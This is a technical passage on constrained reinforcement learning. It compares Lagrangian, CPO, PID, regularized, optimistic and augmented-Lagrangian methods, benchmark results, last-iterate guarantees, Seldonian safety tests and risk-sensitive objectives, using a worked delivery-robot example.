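Paternain and colleagues prove that the full version gets within some distance of the optimal value after a bounded number of multiplier updates. That distance depends on the step size, the flexibility of the network, and how well the learner solves each ordinary problem. However, the theorem is about the value $D(\lambda)$, which can be nearly right while the policy is unsafe. At $\lambda$ = 78, for example, the robot's value is 7.16, about 0.01 above the optimum, but the policy with that value always takes the short road and crashes on 5% of trips.

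Their experiment resembles the robot's problem. A learner on a grid must reach a goal by one of two bridges, and the bridge on the shorter route is unsafe. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step elsewhere, and it must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. When the researchers solved each policy problem exactly, the gap effectively vanished. When they took one gradient step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly and settled near zero. Both versions learned to cross the safe bridge. When they forced the policy to treat each large block of the grid as a single state, the gap grew, and the version with the largest blocks never learned a successful route.

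### PPO and TRPO with a multiplier

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and proximal policy optimization (PPO) are two popular algorithms for training neural network policies. Both improve the policy using estimates of the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is how much better action $a$ is in state $s$ than the policy's average behavior there. Large changes based on noisy estimates can ruin a policy, so both algorithms keep each update small. TRPO limits the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones. PPO removes the incentive to change the probability of a sampled action by more than a set fraction, often 20%.

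The Lagrangian versions keep this machinery and change its input. In each round, PPO-Lagrangian

1. runs the current policy and records rewards and costs separately;
2. compares the average cost per episode with the limit and updates $\lambda$;
3. estimates one advantage for reward, $A_r$, and another for cost, $A_c$;
4. runs the usual PPO update on the combined advantage $A_r - \lambda A_c$.

TRPO-Lagrangian uses TRPO's update in the last step. Suppose the robot currently takes each road half the time. The short road's reward advantage is 9.5 − 7.735 = 1.765, and its cost advantage is 0.05 − 0.0275 = 0.0225. At $\lambda$ = 50 the combined advantage is 0.64, so the update makes the robot more likely to take the short road. At $\lambda$ = 100 it is −0.485, so the update makes the robot less likely to take it.

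*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a "learned price of constraint violation" and notes that the method needs relatively small changes to existing code. This probably explains much of the method's popularity. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, still uses PPO-Lagrangian as a baseline. The method also works with soft actor-critic (SAC), which needs fewer trials because it reuses old experience, although *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* warns that its value estimates are biased.

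The designer still has to tune the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of an open-source library of safe learning algorithms, states that setting either too high can lead to low reward, and too low to violations. Neither PPO-Lagrangian nor TRPO-Lagrangian guarantees that any particular policy during training meets the limit. The theory guarantees at most that training converges to a good feasible solution, under assumptions that neural networks rarely satisfy exactly.

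### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every update. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), predicts the cost of a new policy before adopting it, using data from the current one. At each update it solves

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_r(s,a)\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\bigl[A_C(s,a)\bigr] \le d, \quad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) \le \delta$$

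The states in these averages come from the old policy and the actions come from the new one. The cost prediction is therefore slightly wrong, because a policy that acts differently also visits different states. Limiting the KL divergence to $\delta$ keeps the error small, and Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's true expected cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

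where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy, in absolute value, in any state.

The policy can still exceed the cost limit by up to the extra term, which can be very large. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $\delta$ = 0.01, the extra term is 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$. If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.1, the bound allows an expected cost 140 above the limit. Reducing this excess to 1 would require a $\delta$ of about 0.0000005, and training would make very little progress. For the robot, the bound is exact, because a one-step task has no later states to mispredict and the extra term disappears. With perfect estimates, a robot that initially takes the short road one time in ten would increase that share in small steps and stop at 1/3.

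In practice, CPO also replaces the return and the cost with linear approximations around the current policy, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. It solves this simpler problem by computing new multipliers at every update, then shrinks the proposed step until sample estimates satisfy the constraints. If the policy has already broken the limit and no permitted step can fix it, CPO temporarily ignores reward and takes a step purely to reduce cost. Achiam and colleagues also build in a margin by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

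"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested its method, CPO, on simulated robots that ran in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. The tests used five random seeds for the simplest robot and ten for the others. In every experiment, CPO brought the cost close to the limit. A method with a gradually updated multiplier also usually ended with a policy that met the limit, but its cost went up and down during training. On one task, a four-legged robot met the limit until it learned to run, around the 350th iteration, when its cost rose faster than the multiplier could respond. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest environments but could substantially reduce the return. Fixed penalties did worse on the four-legged robot's circle task, where a weight of 1 led to massive costs and a weight of 5 kept the robot from ever learning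 to earn reward.

These results favor CPO, but most of the comparisons measured the cost with the safety margin included, and later comparisons have been less favorable to CPO.

### Controlling the multiplier with PID

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, kept the simple multiplier but changed how it responds. They observed that the usual update is a form of integral control. It adds up past violations, so the multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. The multiplier is therefore too high by the time the cost falls to the limit, and this lag produces oscillations.

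Their remedy is PID control, a standard technique in engineering, which uses proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$\lambda_k = \max\bigl(0,\ K_P\,\xi_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\bigr)$$

- $\xi_k = J_C(\pi_k) - d$ is the current excess over the limit, so the proportional term reacts immediately and drops as soon as the cost does.
- $I_k = \max(0,\ I_{k-1} + \xi_k)$ is the accumulated excess. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, this term alone gives the usual update.
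- $\partial_k = \max(0,\ J_C(\pi_k) - J_C(\pi_{k-1}))$ is the latest increase in cost, so the derivative term can act before the policy reaches the limit.

Suppose the robot's crash rate rises from 0.010 to 0.018 between two updates, and the limit is 0.02. The integral and proportional terms still push the multiplier down, because the crash rate is below the limit. The derivative term pushes it up by 0.008$K_D$.

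The mathematical argument for the proportional term comes from a simplified version of the problem, with continuous time and a constraint that must hold with equality. If $x$ is the vector of policy parameters and $g(x)$ is the amount by which the constraint is off, training follows the equation of an oscillator:

$$\ddot{x} + \bigl(A + \beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}\bigr)\,\dot{x} + \alpha\,g\,\nabla g = 0$$

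Here $A$ is the natural damping, which depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint, $\alpha$ is the multiplier's learning rate, and $\beta$ is the strength of the proportional term. The matrix $\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$ can add damping but never remove it. The new terms vanish once the system settles, so they don't change the solution. Stooke and colleagues leave a more rigorous analysis of the coefficients for later work and give no bound on constraint violations during training.

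In the paper's example, a four-legged robot presses buttons under a cost limit of 200. The usual update made the cost and the multiplier oscillate throughout training, while PID control damped the oscillations and kept the cost within the limit. The paper also introduces a way to make tuning independent of the relative scales of reward and cost. Dependence on these scales is a persistent problem with fixed penalties.

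Other researchers have had less success with PID. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the ordinary TRPO-Lagrangian, even after considerable tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID still lags and is sensitive to its settings. They replace it with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and report up to 74% fewer violations and up to 67% lower average cost.

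### From Safety Gym to current measurements

Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym in 2019 so that researchers could compare such algorithms on the same tasks. Its simulated robots move to a goal, press buttons or push a box, and incur a cost for touching hazards. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or beat CPO in the original comparison. I find this result more convincing because Achiam was the lead author of the CPO paper. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark with more types of robot, also found Lagrangian methods the safest overall, followed by methods based on CPO, although the Lagrangian methods had difficulty earning reward with robot arms.

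Early work on Safety Gym used a cost limit of 25 per episode, and the ranking of methods depends on the limit. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set it to 0 and found that training became unstable and that the Lagrangian methods could not earn a reasonable reward.

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) made the most systematic measurements in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a EurIPS workshop as *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They used eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym: four navigation tasks with cost limits of 10 and 25, and four running tasks with cost limits of 25 and 400. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between return and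 cost. They then compared the best fixed multiplier for each limit with the usual multiplier update and with PID, using ten seeds and 35 million steps per run. The whole study took 2,480 runs.

These are the average costs over the last 5% of training on the navigation tasks:

| Task | Limit | Best fixed multiplier | Usual update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 3.91 | 9.61 | 4.10 |
| Goal | 10 | 8.49 | 9.06 | 27.47 |
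| Button | 10 | 11.39 | 7.78 | 15.56 |
| Push | 10 | 11.88 | 8.88 | 10.68 |
| Circle | 25 | 4.75 | 19.94 | 23.37 |
| Goal | 25 | 25.48 | 25.52 | 30.84 |
| Button | 25 | 14.11 | 26.73 | 24.85 |
| Push | 25 | 28.05 | 25.35 | 20.36 |

At a limit of 10, the usual update met the limit on all four tasks and PID met it on one. At a limit of 25, PID met it on three tasks and the usual update on one, though the usual update exceeded the limit by less than 2 on each of the other three. Which method looked better therefore depended on the limit. The comparison is also a little unfair to PID, because Spoor and colleagues set the derivative coefficient to zero and kept the other two coefficients the same throughout.

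The loss in return from a tighter limit varied just as much. With the usual update, lowering the limit from 25 to 10 made no meaningful difference to the return on Circle, but cut it from 22.83 to 6.62 on Goal and from 5.59 to 0.47 on Button, where the robot was then safe mostly because it did very little.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem with the multiplier. If the policy is fixed, the multiplier that minimizes the Lagrangian jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as the cost crosses the limit. The paper's method, SDLA, makes the response gradual. It adds the average cost to a second average that gives more weight to episodes with high penalized return, and turns the penalty on when the sum exceeds the limit. If every episode has the same cost, the penalty starts when that cost exceeds half the limit.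 SDLA finds the multiplier by direct search, which doesn't need a learning rate.

They tested SDLA with five seeds on five simulated running and swimming tasks, with a cost limit of 25. Unconstrained PPO had average costs of 165 to 958 on these tasks.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost | PPO-SDLA return | PPO-SDLA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,206 | 22.46 | 3,200 | 19.73 |
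| HalfCheetah | 2,940 | 18.72 | 3,027 | 19.81 |
| Hopper | 962 | 13.96 | 1,682 | 14.66 |
| Swimmer | 65 | 28.02 | 116 | 20.39 |
| Walker2d | 2,982 | 13.49 | 3,147 | 14.24 |

PPO-Lagrangian and SDLA reach similar final costs on most tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the limit only on Swimmer. They differ more during training. On Ant, PPO-Lagrangian was over the limit in 38.7% of updates and SDLA in 6.7%. On Walker2d, PPO-Lagrangian was over in 41.7% and SDLA in 13.0%.

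Yu and colleagues also used HASARD, which has six tasks at three difficulty levels, all seen through a first-person camera. The cost limit was 5 on three tasks and 50 on the others. SDLA's average cost met the limit in all 18 settings, while PID's did in nine and PPO-Lagrangian's in three. PID never exceeded a limit by more than 5%, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded one by more than 15% only once, with a cost of 9.74 against a limit of 5. SDLA's cost was often far below the limit. In one setting it averaged 12.80 against a limit of 50, and SDLA still received more than twice PID's reward.

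This is promising, but Yu and colleagues were testing their own method. The HASARD results for the other methods come from archived runs, three per method, compared with five for SDLA. Their convergence theorem covers small problems where the policy is a table of action probabilities, not the neural networks used in the experiments.

### What a limit on the average allows

All of these algorithms limit expected cost, and a policy can meet such a limit even if some of its episodes have costs far above it. For example, a policy meets a limit of 25 if one episode in ten has a cost of 250 and the rest have none. In general, if costs are never negative, a limit of $d$ allows a fraction $1/m$ of episodes to have a cost of $m$ times $d$.

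*Saute RL* shows how large the difference can be in practice. On a Safety Gym task in which a simulated car drives to a goal, it reports these costs per episode, measured during training:

| Method | Average cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| PID | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |

PID has the lowest average cost in this table but the highest 99th-percentile cost, exceeding even the unconstrained learner's. Someone who looked only at the average would choose the method with the most harmful rare episodes.

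The robot's cost has no such tail within a single trip, because each trip's cost is either 0 or 1. But the average still hides differences in risk between trips. Under the best policy for a 2% limit, every trip on the short road has a 5% chance of a crash, and five sixths of all crashes happen on these trips. Safer trips elsewhere do not protect the people who live on the short road. Similarly, in a task with many starting states, a policy can meet the limit on average but be dangerous from a few of them.

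Discounting weakens the limit further. With $\gamma$ = 0.99, a crash 500 steps into an episode adds less than 0.007 to the discounted cost, so a policy could crash that late in every episode and still meet a limit of 0.02. A designer who cares equally about early and late crashes should limit the undiscounted cost. Accounting for the worst episodes requires an objective that depends on more than the average cost.

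## Whether the final policy is safe, or only the average of the policies

A Lagrangian method can meet a cost limit on average over training and still end with a policy that exceeds it. Many convergence guarantees cover only the average, but the designer deploys a single policy, usually the last one.

The delivery robot with a 2% crash limit shows how this happens. With a step size of 500, the multiplier climbs to 90 and then repeats the same three updates forever:

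| Multiplier | Policy | Crash probability | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Always the long road | 0.005 | 5.97 |
| 82.5 | Always the long road | 0.005 | 5.97 |
| 75 | Always the short road | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| Average | | 0.02 | 7.15 |

The average crash probability and return equal those of the best permitted policy, which takes the short road one time in three. But the robot never follows that policy during training. If training stops at an arbitrary update, there is a one-in-three chance that the final policy always takes the short road, and the robot then crashes 2.5 times as often as the owner allows.

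A smaller step size doesn't fix this. With a step size of 5, the robot still switches roads completely each time the multiplier crosses 78.4, even though the multiplier stays within 0.15 of that value and appears to have converged.

### Deploying the average

The designer could save every policy from training and have the system pick one at random for each episode. Many of the proofs are about this kind of policy, called a mixture policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that storing all the policies takes a lot of memory and that any one of them may violate the limit badly. How much the second objection matters for the robot depends on how often it picks a policy. If it picks a new one before every trip, it crashes on 2% of trips in the long run, the same rate as the best permitted policy. If each robot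 in a fleet picks once and keeps its policy, about a third of the robots each crash on 5% of their trips.

As in the proof by Paternain and colleagues, a single policy with the same average return and cost always exists. But computing it requires knowing how often each training policy visits each state, which is impractical in a large task. Averaging the weights of the neural networks is easy, but Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, call it ineffective because a network with averaged weights doesn't behave like the average of the networks.

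They also show that averaging over training runs can hide the problem. They trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a threshold. The learning curve looked stable when averaged over several runs, but in a single run the walker swung between walking normally, which broke the height limit, and lying on the ground. Spoor and colleagues also report average costs, and an average below the limit doesn't show that each of the ten final policies met it.

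### How regret lets violations cancel

Theorists often measure a learner by its regret, the total amount by which it falls short over $K$ episodes. For a cost limit $d$, there are two ways to add up the violations:

$$R_{\text{weak}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(J_C(\pi_k)-d\bigr), \qquad R_{\text{strong}}(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(0,\ J_C(\pi_k)-d\bigr)$$

A good bound is sublinear, meaning that regret grows more slowly than $K$, so the regret per episode shrinks towards zero. In weak regret, an episode below the limit cancels one above it. The robot's three repeating policies contribute 0.03, −0.015 and −0.015, which add up to zero. If the robot cycles through them, using each for one trip, its weak regret over 3,000 trips is zero, but its strong regret is 30. The returns cancel in the same way.

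*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) credits Efroni and colleagues with pointing out this flaw, known as error cancellation, in 2020. Before this paper, all regret bounds for algorithms that update the policy and the multiplier together either allowed cancellation or came with an exponential running time. The usual algorithm oscillates, so a better proof alone would not have been enough. Müller and colleagues changed the algorithm by adding the regularization described below, and proved a strong regret bound of order $K^{0.93}$.

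This bound caps the number of episodes that can exceed the limit by any fixed amount, which a bound on weak regret does not. But the guarantee improves slowly. The exponent is 13/14 before rounding, so halving the bound on the fraction of unsafe episodes takes $2^{14}$, or about 16,000, times as many episodes. Methods based on linear programming already had a strong-regret bound of order $K^{0.5}$, but most deep learning methods for CMDPs instead update a policy and a multiplier.

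Müller and colleagues tested the algorithm on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. The ordinary method kept violating the constraint throughout the run, and changing its learning rate affected the speed of its oscillations but not their size. The regularized method settled down. However, they chose its settings by experiment, because the theorem's settings would have needed many more episodes to show any benefit.

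### Regularizing the policy and the multiplier

Last-iterate convergence means that the policy at the end of training, and not only the average, approaches the best return and meets the limit. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, get it by adding two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\bigl(J_C(\pi)-d\bigr) + \tau\left(\mathcal{H}(\pi)+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\right)$$

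Here $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly over the actions, and $\tau$ is a small weight. In the simplified form that Müller and colleagues use, each round makes two updates:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\bigl(\eta\,Q_k(s,a)\bigr), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = (1-\eta\tau)\lambda_k + \eta\bigl(J_C(\pi_k)-d\bigr)$$

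The multiplier also has to stay between zero and a fixed maximum. $Q_k(s,a)$ is the expected total of reward minus $\lambda_k$ times cost, plus the entropy bonus, when starting with action $a$ in state $s$. The entropy bonus makes the policy shift gradually, rather than jump, as the multiplier changes. The factor $1-\eta\tau$ shrinks the multiplier slightly at every update, which damps the oscillation.

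However, the multiplier stops moving when $J_C(\pi)-d = \tau\lambda$, so the policy settles slightly above the limit. With $\tau$ = 0.0001, the robot would crash on about 2.8% of trips, 0.78 percentage points above its 2% limit. Ding and colleagues suggest correcting for this by aiming for a stricter limit. If the designer sets the limit at 1.22%, the robot's crash rate settles at 2%, but a designer who doesn't know the optimal multiplier has to guess how much stricter to make the limit.

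Ding and colleagues prove that the last policy comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return and of the limit after about $1/\epsilon^6$ updates, so halving $\epsilon$ takes about 64 times as many updates. They assume that some policy meets the limit by some margin, and they keep every action's probability above a small minimum. They treat one constraint and say the theory extends readily to several. Müller and colleagues disagree that the extension is easy, and their own proof covers several constraints but needs about $1/\epsilon^{10}$ updates.

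### Optimistic updates

Moskovitz and colleagues leave the objective alone and change the gradient. In place of the current gradient $g_k$, both the policy and the multiplier use

$$\tilde g_k = 2g_k - g_{k-1} = g_k + (g_k - g_{k-1})$$

The added term is based on the assumption that the gradient will change again as it just did. Optimization researchers call this an optimistic update, but "optimistic" here doesn't refer to safety.

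In the simplest example, one player picks $x$ to make the product $xy$ small and the other picks $y$ to make it large. The equilibrium is at (0, 0). The ordinary gradient step is always at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so the players circle it. If both move at once with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.01}$, and after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far away as when they started. With optimistic gradients, the distance eventually shrinks by about 0.5% per step.

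Making only the multiplier optimistic, and leaving the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged, doesn't guarantee that the policy will settle. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that there are games where one optimistic player and one ordinary player never settle. This result doesn't rule out other methods that adjust only the multiplier, such as PID control, but it is a reason not to assume that a smoother multiplier will make the policy settle.

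They prove that their method converges in the last iterate but give no rate for CMDPs. Ding and colleagues also developed an optimistic method, for which the number of updates needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$. The proof assumes that all optimal policies visit the states equally often and that an episode can start in any state. In their own small experiment, the ordinary method ended with a policy that violated the constraint. The regularized method met the constraint at a slightly lower return, and the optimistic method met it with the highest return of the four. PID barely oscillated but had a far lower return. All four methods used the same step size, so PID might have done better with more tuning.

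### Regularizing only the multiplier

Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, drop the entropy term and keep only a quadratic term in the multiplier, with weight $\omega$. Their algorithm, C-PG, takes a gradient step on the policy and then updates the multiplier using the new policy's cost. For a fixed policy, the best multiplier is $\max(0, J_C(\pi)-d)/\omega$. Substituting this into the regularized Lagrangian gives

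$$J(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\omega}\max\bigl(0,\ J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)^2$$

This is the squared penalty on the excess again, with a weight of $1/(2\omega)$, so the policy still settles slightly above the limit.

C-PG can handle several constraints and continuous states and actions, such as steering angles. The proof assumes gradient domination, which roughly means that the gradient is small only where the policy is nearly optimal for the current multiplier. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives two examples where this condition holds, and in both the policy is a table with separate entries for each state.

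Even in a table, the condition can be weak in practice. Suppose the robot's policy is a softmax, which turns a score for each action into a probability, and the robot takes the short road with probability 0.999. At a multiplier of 90, switching to the long road would improve the Lagrangian by about 0.52, but the gradient is only about 0.0005 because it is proportional to 0.999 × 0.001. The robot would take a very long time to learn to leave the short road, and the constants in the convergence rate have to allow for such cases.

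### The augmented Lagrangian

In their paper of May 2026, Lu and colleagues use a classic method from constrained optimization that keeps the multiplier and adds a squared penalty. For a single limit, the augmented Lagrangian is

$$L^\beta(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\max\left(0,\ J_C(\pi)-d+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta}$$

The algorithm finds a policy that nearly maximizes this for the current multiplier, then updates the multiplier:

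$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \frac{\beta}{2}\max\left(J_C(\pi_{k+1})-d,\ -\frac{\lambda_k}{\beta}\right)$$

The second term in the maximum prevents a very safe policy from pulling the multiplier down too sharply.

This works well for the delivery robot. At a multiplier of 78.4, all mixtures of the two roads would tie without the squared term, which favors the mixture with a crash probability of exactly 2%. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and $\beta$ = 20,000. The first policy crashes on 2.4% of trips, just as with a squared penalty of weight 10,000. Each multiplier update then halves the excess, so the next policies crash on 2.2%, 2.1% and 2.05% of trips. The crash rate does not oscillate, but it approaches the limit from above, so a policy taken early would still exceed it.

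In longer tasks, each policy problem is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because the effective reward depends on how far the current policy is from the limit. The reward therefore changes whenever the policy does, so standard tools that assume a fixed reward don't apply directly. Lu and colleagues prove that about $1/\epsilon^6$ gradient evaluations are enough in total if an episode can start in any state.

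### Dual descent

*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, October 2026), from the same team, starts instead from dual descent, the procedure that made the robot flip between roads. Dual descent fully trains a policy for each multiplier. The paper adds an entropy bonus with weight $\tau$, so each multiplier has exactly one best policy, and that policy changes smoothly as the multiplier changes.

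With $\tau$ = 0.05, the robot takes the short road on exactly one third of trips when the multiplier is about 79.2. It crashes on 3.0% of trips at a multiplier of 78.2 and on 1.3% at 80.2. A small error in the multiplier now causes only a moderate error in the crash rate, so the multiplier can converge.

The multiplier update is the usual one, with an optional shrinking factor like the one Ding and colleagues use. Lu and colleagues also analyze a simpler version that makes only $K$ policy updates per multiplier update. Starting from an accurate solution to the first policy problem, it needs about $1/\epsilon^{2+3/2^K}$ gradient evaluations. The exponent is 3.5 for $K=1$ and 2.75 for $K=2$, and it approaches 2 as $K$ grows. After the last multiplier update, the algorithm runs further policy updates to produce the deployed policy. Unlike in their May paper, Lu and colleagues don't assume that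 an episode can start in any state, but they still assume that some policy meets every limit with room to spare.

### Tables, features and neural networks

The October paper compares the guarantees by the number of policy gradient evaluations they require. A tabular policy stores separate action probabilities for each state. A log-linear policy computes a weighted sum of fixed features for each action and turns the sums into probabilities.

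| Method | Tabular policies | Larger problems | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularized | $1/\epsilon^6$ | $1/\epsilon^6$, log-linear | One |
| Ding and colleagues, optimistic | $\log(1/\epsilon)$ | No proof | One |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | No stated rate | No proof | Several |
| Müller and colleagues | $1/\epsilon^{10}$ | No proof | Several |
| Montenegro and colleagues | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^6$, under extra conditions | Several |
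| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | $1/\epsilon^6$ | $1/\epsilon^6$, log-linear | Several |
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent with $K$ = 1 | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ | $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$, log-linear | Several |

These upper bounds leave out constants. According to the October paper, those constants can be arbitrarily large for the optimistic method of Ding and colleagues and for C-PG. For a crash limit of 0.02, an error of 0.01 is half the limit. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$ is ten million and $1/\epsilon^6$ is a trillion.

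The log-linear results also require features that can represent the necessary policies almost perfectly. The permitted approximation error is of order $\epsilon^{16}$ for the augmented Lagrangian, $\epsilon^8$ for Ding and colleagues' method and $\epsilon^4$ for dual descent. When $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\epsilon^{16}$ is $10^{-16}$, an error that few real feature sets could achieve.

Most of this theory also assumes that the learner can compute its policies' returns and costs exactly. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) study a learner that has to estimate them from its own episodes. It uses the regularized updates of Müller and colleagues, but overestimates the value of actions it has rarely tried, which encourages it to explore them. For tabular problems, they reduce the number of episodes needed from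 about $1/\epsilon^{14}$ to $1/\epsilon^6$, mainly because a tighter analysis lets them keep the multiplier's upper bound fixed as $\epsilon$ shrinks. Their proofs also cover more general value estimates and CMDPs whose transitions, rewards and costs are linear in known features. The policy must still be log-linear, and the guarantee depends on the cube root of its fitting error, so an error of 0.001 contributes about 0.1 times a constant. They leave neural-network policies and continuous actions to future work.

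C-PG comes closest to covering neural networks, because its theorem applies to any policy class that satisfies gradient domination, but the rate in the table also requires a condition that fails even for log-linear policies. The evidence that these methods work for deployed deep networks is experimental. Moskovitz and colleagues report last-iterate convergence on simulated control tasks. On Safety Gymnasium, the augmented Lagrangian combined with PPO performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. In another test by Lu and colleagues, on a small grid world with log-linear policies, PPO-Lagrangian again performed about as well as the augmented Lagrangian, although it has no comparable guarantee. The log-linear method of Ding and colleagues, which has such a guarantee, performed poorly. A last-iterate theorem is therefore a weak basis for choosing between algorithms, and an even weaker one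 for trusting a particular trained network.

### Testing the final policy on fresh data

A designer can avoid most of these assumptions by testing the policy that training produced. Philip Thomas, Bruno Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, built such a test into the learning algorithm. They call the result a Seldonian algorithm, after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user specifies a measure of harm $g$, which is positive when behavior is unacceptable, and a tolerated error probability $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is the policy that the algorithm returns from data $D$, the algorithm must satisfy

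$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1-\delta$$

A typical design has three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate policy that has a high return and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate a high-confidence upper bound on the candidate's harm. Return the candidate if the bound is acceptable, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

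The algorithm never returns a policy just because training has ended. One of the paper's examples is adjusting insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes while guarding against more frequent low blood sugar. Researchers have since applied similar tests to language models.

For the delivery robot, the simplest test is a series of trips without a crash. If the true crash probability is at least 0.02, the chance of $n$ trips in a row without a crash is at most $0.98^n$. To limit the chance of wrongly passing such a policy to 5%, the owner needs

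$$0.98^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3$$

The robot therefore has to complete 149 trips without a crash before the owner can claim, with 95% confidence, that its crash probability is at most 0.02.

The best policy for a 2% crash limit would usually fail a test that requires 149 trips without a crash. It crashes on exactly 2% of trips, so its chance of passing is 4.9%. More trips wouldn't help, because a test that passes policies just above the limit at most 5% of the time will also pass a policy exactly at the limit at most about 5% of the time. Lagrangian methods push the policy towards the limit, because taking less risk than allowed lowers return. But the closer a safe policy is to the limit, the less likely it is to pass.

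Even the long road, with a crash probability of 0.005, passes the 149-trip test only 47% of the time. A test of 386 trips that allows up to three crashes gives the same level of confidence, and the long road passes it 87% of the time. Tightening the training limit from 2% to 1% lowers the expected return from 7.15 to 6.36, and the resulting policy passes the longer test only 46% of the time. Raising that to about 80% takes roughly 1,000 trips.

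The test must use trips that weren't used to choose the policy. If training oscillates, a designer might pick the saved policy with the lowest measured crash rate. Some of that low rate is probably luck, so testing on the same trips would probably make the policy look safer than it is. Repeated testing causes a similar problem. If the owner tests 20 different policies that all crash on 2% of trips, each on its own 149 trips, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The owner would have to lower the error probability of each test to keep that overall chance at 5%.

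The calculation also assumes that the trips are independent, that the policy doesn't change after the test, and that the roads in the test are the roads the robot will use.

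## Objectives that weigh the worst outcomes more heavily

Penalties and cost limits apply to averages, so they can still allow a few disastrous episodes. To guard against these, a designer can replace the expected return with a measure that weights bad episodes more heavily than their probability alone would. The best-known measures are the worst possible return, the expected return minus a multiple of the variance, exponential utility, and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over a chosen share of the worst episodes, such as the worst 5%.

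They rate the delivery robot's options as follows, with no separate charge for a crash:

| Objective | Short road | Long road | Staying put | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 9.5 | 5.97 | 1 | Short road |
| Worst possible return | 0 | 0 | 1 | Staying put |
| Expected return minus variance | 4.75 | 5.79 | 1 | Long road |
| Exponential utility, parameter −1 | 2.99 | 4.90 | 1 | Long road |
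| CVaR, worst 5% | 0 | 5.4 | 1 | Long road |
| CVaR, worst 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | Staying put |

### The worst possible outcome

The most cautious objective looks only at the worst episode that can happen under a policy:

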